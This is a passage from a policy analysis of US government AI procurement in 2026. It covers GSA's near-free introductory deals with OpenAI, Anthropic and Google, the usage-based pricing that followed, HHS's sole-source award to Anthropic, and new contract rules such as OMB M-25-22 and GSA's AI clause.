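Ordinary competitors cannot match a price like this. Under the formula in the earlier example, a $1 bid gets a price score of 100, and a rival's $500,000 bid gets practically zero. Even if price counts for only 30% of the total, a weight that would normally protect quality, the rival needs a quality score about 43 points higher to win.

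Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, warned in a March 2026 paper that employees build their work around one company's tool, so by the time the offer ends, the disruption of leaving may cost more than a new license. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. She also pointed out that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contains a warning against prices below cost.

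GSA's defense is that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. This is a good argument, since trying a finished product on real work is one of the main advantages of buying AI. But an agency learns much more by trying two products on the same work and recording the results than by giving one product to everybody for a year, which will mostly show whether employees have got used to it.

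Low introductory prices don't necessarily cost the government more overall. Competition can force vendors who expect later profits to lower their first price, as with the road contractors who all expected to profit from later changes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut their prices to almost nothing within weeks of each other, which suggests they were competing for the same future business. The government may have received some of their later profits in advance, through a year of nearly free AI.

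The official savings are less convincing. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and giving roughly 3.5 million employees access, or about $400 per employee. GSA didn't explain in its announcement what it compared the prices with. If it used normal prices for everyone with access, the figure is too high, because no agency would have paid full price for employees who hardly use AI. GSA staff told GAO they didn't expect most employees to use the chatbots on USAi extensively.

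### What happened when the deals ended

The offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to charging for use, while Google has kept its old price for now:

| Company | Introductory price | Terms after the original deal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with no license fee or minimum order |
| Anthropic | $1 | Same price until the end of October 2026, then 40% off usage with no minimum purchase |
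| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

The details come from GSA, FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026), and Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). Reports differ on whether Anthropic's $1 price was per agency or per user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the license fee the company has dropped was $15 per user per month. OpenAI is also offering the new terms to state, local and tribal governments, many of which have less bargaining power than the federal government.

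Agencies now pay for tokens, so their bills depend on how much their employees use the models. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees and pays half the list price for GPT-6.2 Astra. Of these employees, 9,900 ask ten short questions a day, which costs about $45 per person per year. The other 100 are programmers whose AI agents read 10 million tokens and write 500,000 every working day, which costs about $12,500 per person per year. The total is about $1.7 million, and 1% of the staff account for roughly three-quarters of it. If another 100 employees start using agents as heavily as the programmers do, the bill rises by $1.25 million.

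The agency can limit its spending by capping each employee's use, but it may then cut off the people who get the most out of AI. A 50% discount protects the agency only as long as the company doesn't raise its list price. But with usage pricing, the agency no longer pays for licenses that nobody uses, which is why GSA chose it for USAi.

The experience of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows why Tillipman was worried. HHS gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer. In October 2026, with the offer about to end, HHS announced plans to give Anthropic a contract without competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarizing. Tillipman replied that these were fairly general chatbot services,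 and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence.

HHS described the contract as a limited one to keep the service running while it prepares a competition in which several vendors can win agreements. Taking a tool away from a whole department and replacing it with a similar one a few months later would be disruptive. But HHS had known since the previous year that the offer would expire, and could have started the competition earlier.

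Another case from the same department suggests that agencies can switch AI suppliers. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had used Claude in a chatbot called Elsa. It began moving Elsa to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government because of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Replacing the model behind an agency's own chatbot may be easier than replacing a product that employees use directly, because employees can keep the same interface and habits. The ban also shows that an agency may have to change suppliers for reasons unrelated to price or quality.

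So far, the renewals don't prove that agencies have lost bargaining power. Two companies offered large discounts without asking for a minimum purchase, and the third kept its price at 47 cents. But private customers may get discounts too, and the terms agencies are offered when these deals end will be a better test. OpenAI's deal runs until the end of 2028, when many employees will have relied on ChatGPT for more than three years.

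### Rules for buying AI in late 2026

The main US guidance on buying AI is M-25-22, a memorandum that the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It encourages agencies to describe the results they want instead of the work the vendor must do. It tells them to test AI before the award and to keep checking it afterwards. When agencies run their own tests, they should use data that the vendor can't see and that resembles what the system will handle in practice. This would make it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the test.

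A GSA clause for contracts to buy AI also became mandatory on 19 October 2026. An early draft built on M-25-22 and other federal policies, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the final version requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their language models give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty. The government may run its own automated tests and stop using a model at any time. The clause also covers AI features in document and productivity tools, so it may apply to some of the AI that agencies get as part of other software.

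If a change to the model makes it noticeably less accurate, less safe or more biased, the contractor must tell the government within seven days. This partly addresses the problem of model upgrades, but a vendor can report only what it notices, so the claims agency would still need its own test questions. The right to stop using a model also helps only if the agency has another ready, which HHS would have found difficult in October.

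Over the summer, vendors objected to a draft clause that GSA had published in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia pointed out that a publisher of free, open models might never see government data and couldn't meet the draft's conditions. GSA then limited the subcontractor duties to subcontractors that handle government data, but kept the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause.

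The vendors had a point, since making a company responsible for something it can't control may only raise its price or keep it from bidding. But if the main contractor weren't responsible, an agency with a faulty chatbot might have nobody to hold to account. The contractor can at least choose which model to use and test it before delivery.

A presidential order from July 2025 also requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed that phrase from most of its clause, and Tillipman welcomed the change because she considered the requirement unworkable, both technically and in a contract. The government may still check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A vendor can't test its product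 against an undefined requirement, and an official could use one to reject a vendor for other reasons. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

In Europe, the main tool is a set of voluntary model clauses that public buyers can attach to a contract. The March 2025 version covers matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, mostly taken from the EU's AI Act. It leaves payment and acceptance to the rest of the contract. British guidelines from 2020 advise buyers to focus on the problem they want to solve rather than a particular solution.

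| | Specification | Choice of vendor | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Favors desired results over detailed tasks, and requires terms on data and vendor lock-in | Encourages tests before the award | Encourages clear prices and suggests incentives |
| GSA's AI clause | Adds duties on accuracy, model changes and government data | No major change | Caps what a contractor owes for shutting a system down after a termination for cause, at 25% of the order |
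| EU model clauses | Add duties on risk, data and oversight | No change | No change |

Most of the new rules therefore add to the specification, and few affect how agencies choose a vendor or pay for AI. Some of the added duties are also hard to test. An agency can easily check whether a vendor reported a change within seven days, but the two sides, or eventually a court, will have to decide what "reasonable efforts" means.

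There is little evidence on whether agencies follow the rules. GAO reviewed the policies in force in September 2025 and found that the four agencies weren't ready to share what they had learned, which they should do under M-25-22. But they still had three months before OMB's deadline of 29 December 2025 for bringing their policies into line with the memorandum. GSA's clause is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

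Homeland Security's updated AI policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). A power like this could have helped a FEMA team that had no time for a full review before a disaster. But it also means the department may apply its policy less strictly than written, unless it publishes its waivers and the reasons for them.

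Rules for contracts don't cover AI tools that employees use without a contract. In a Thomson Reuters study from the summer of 2026, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organization hadn't approved.
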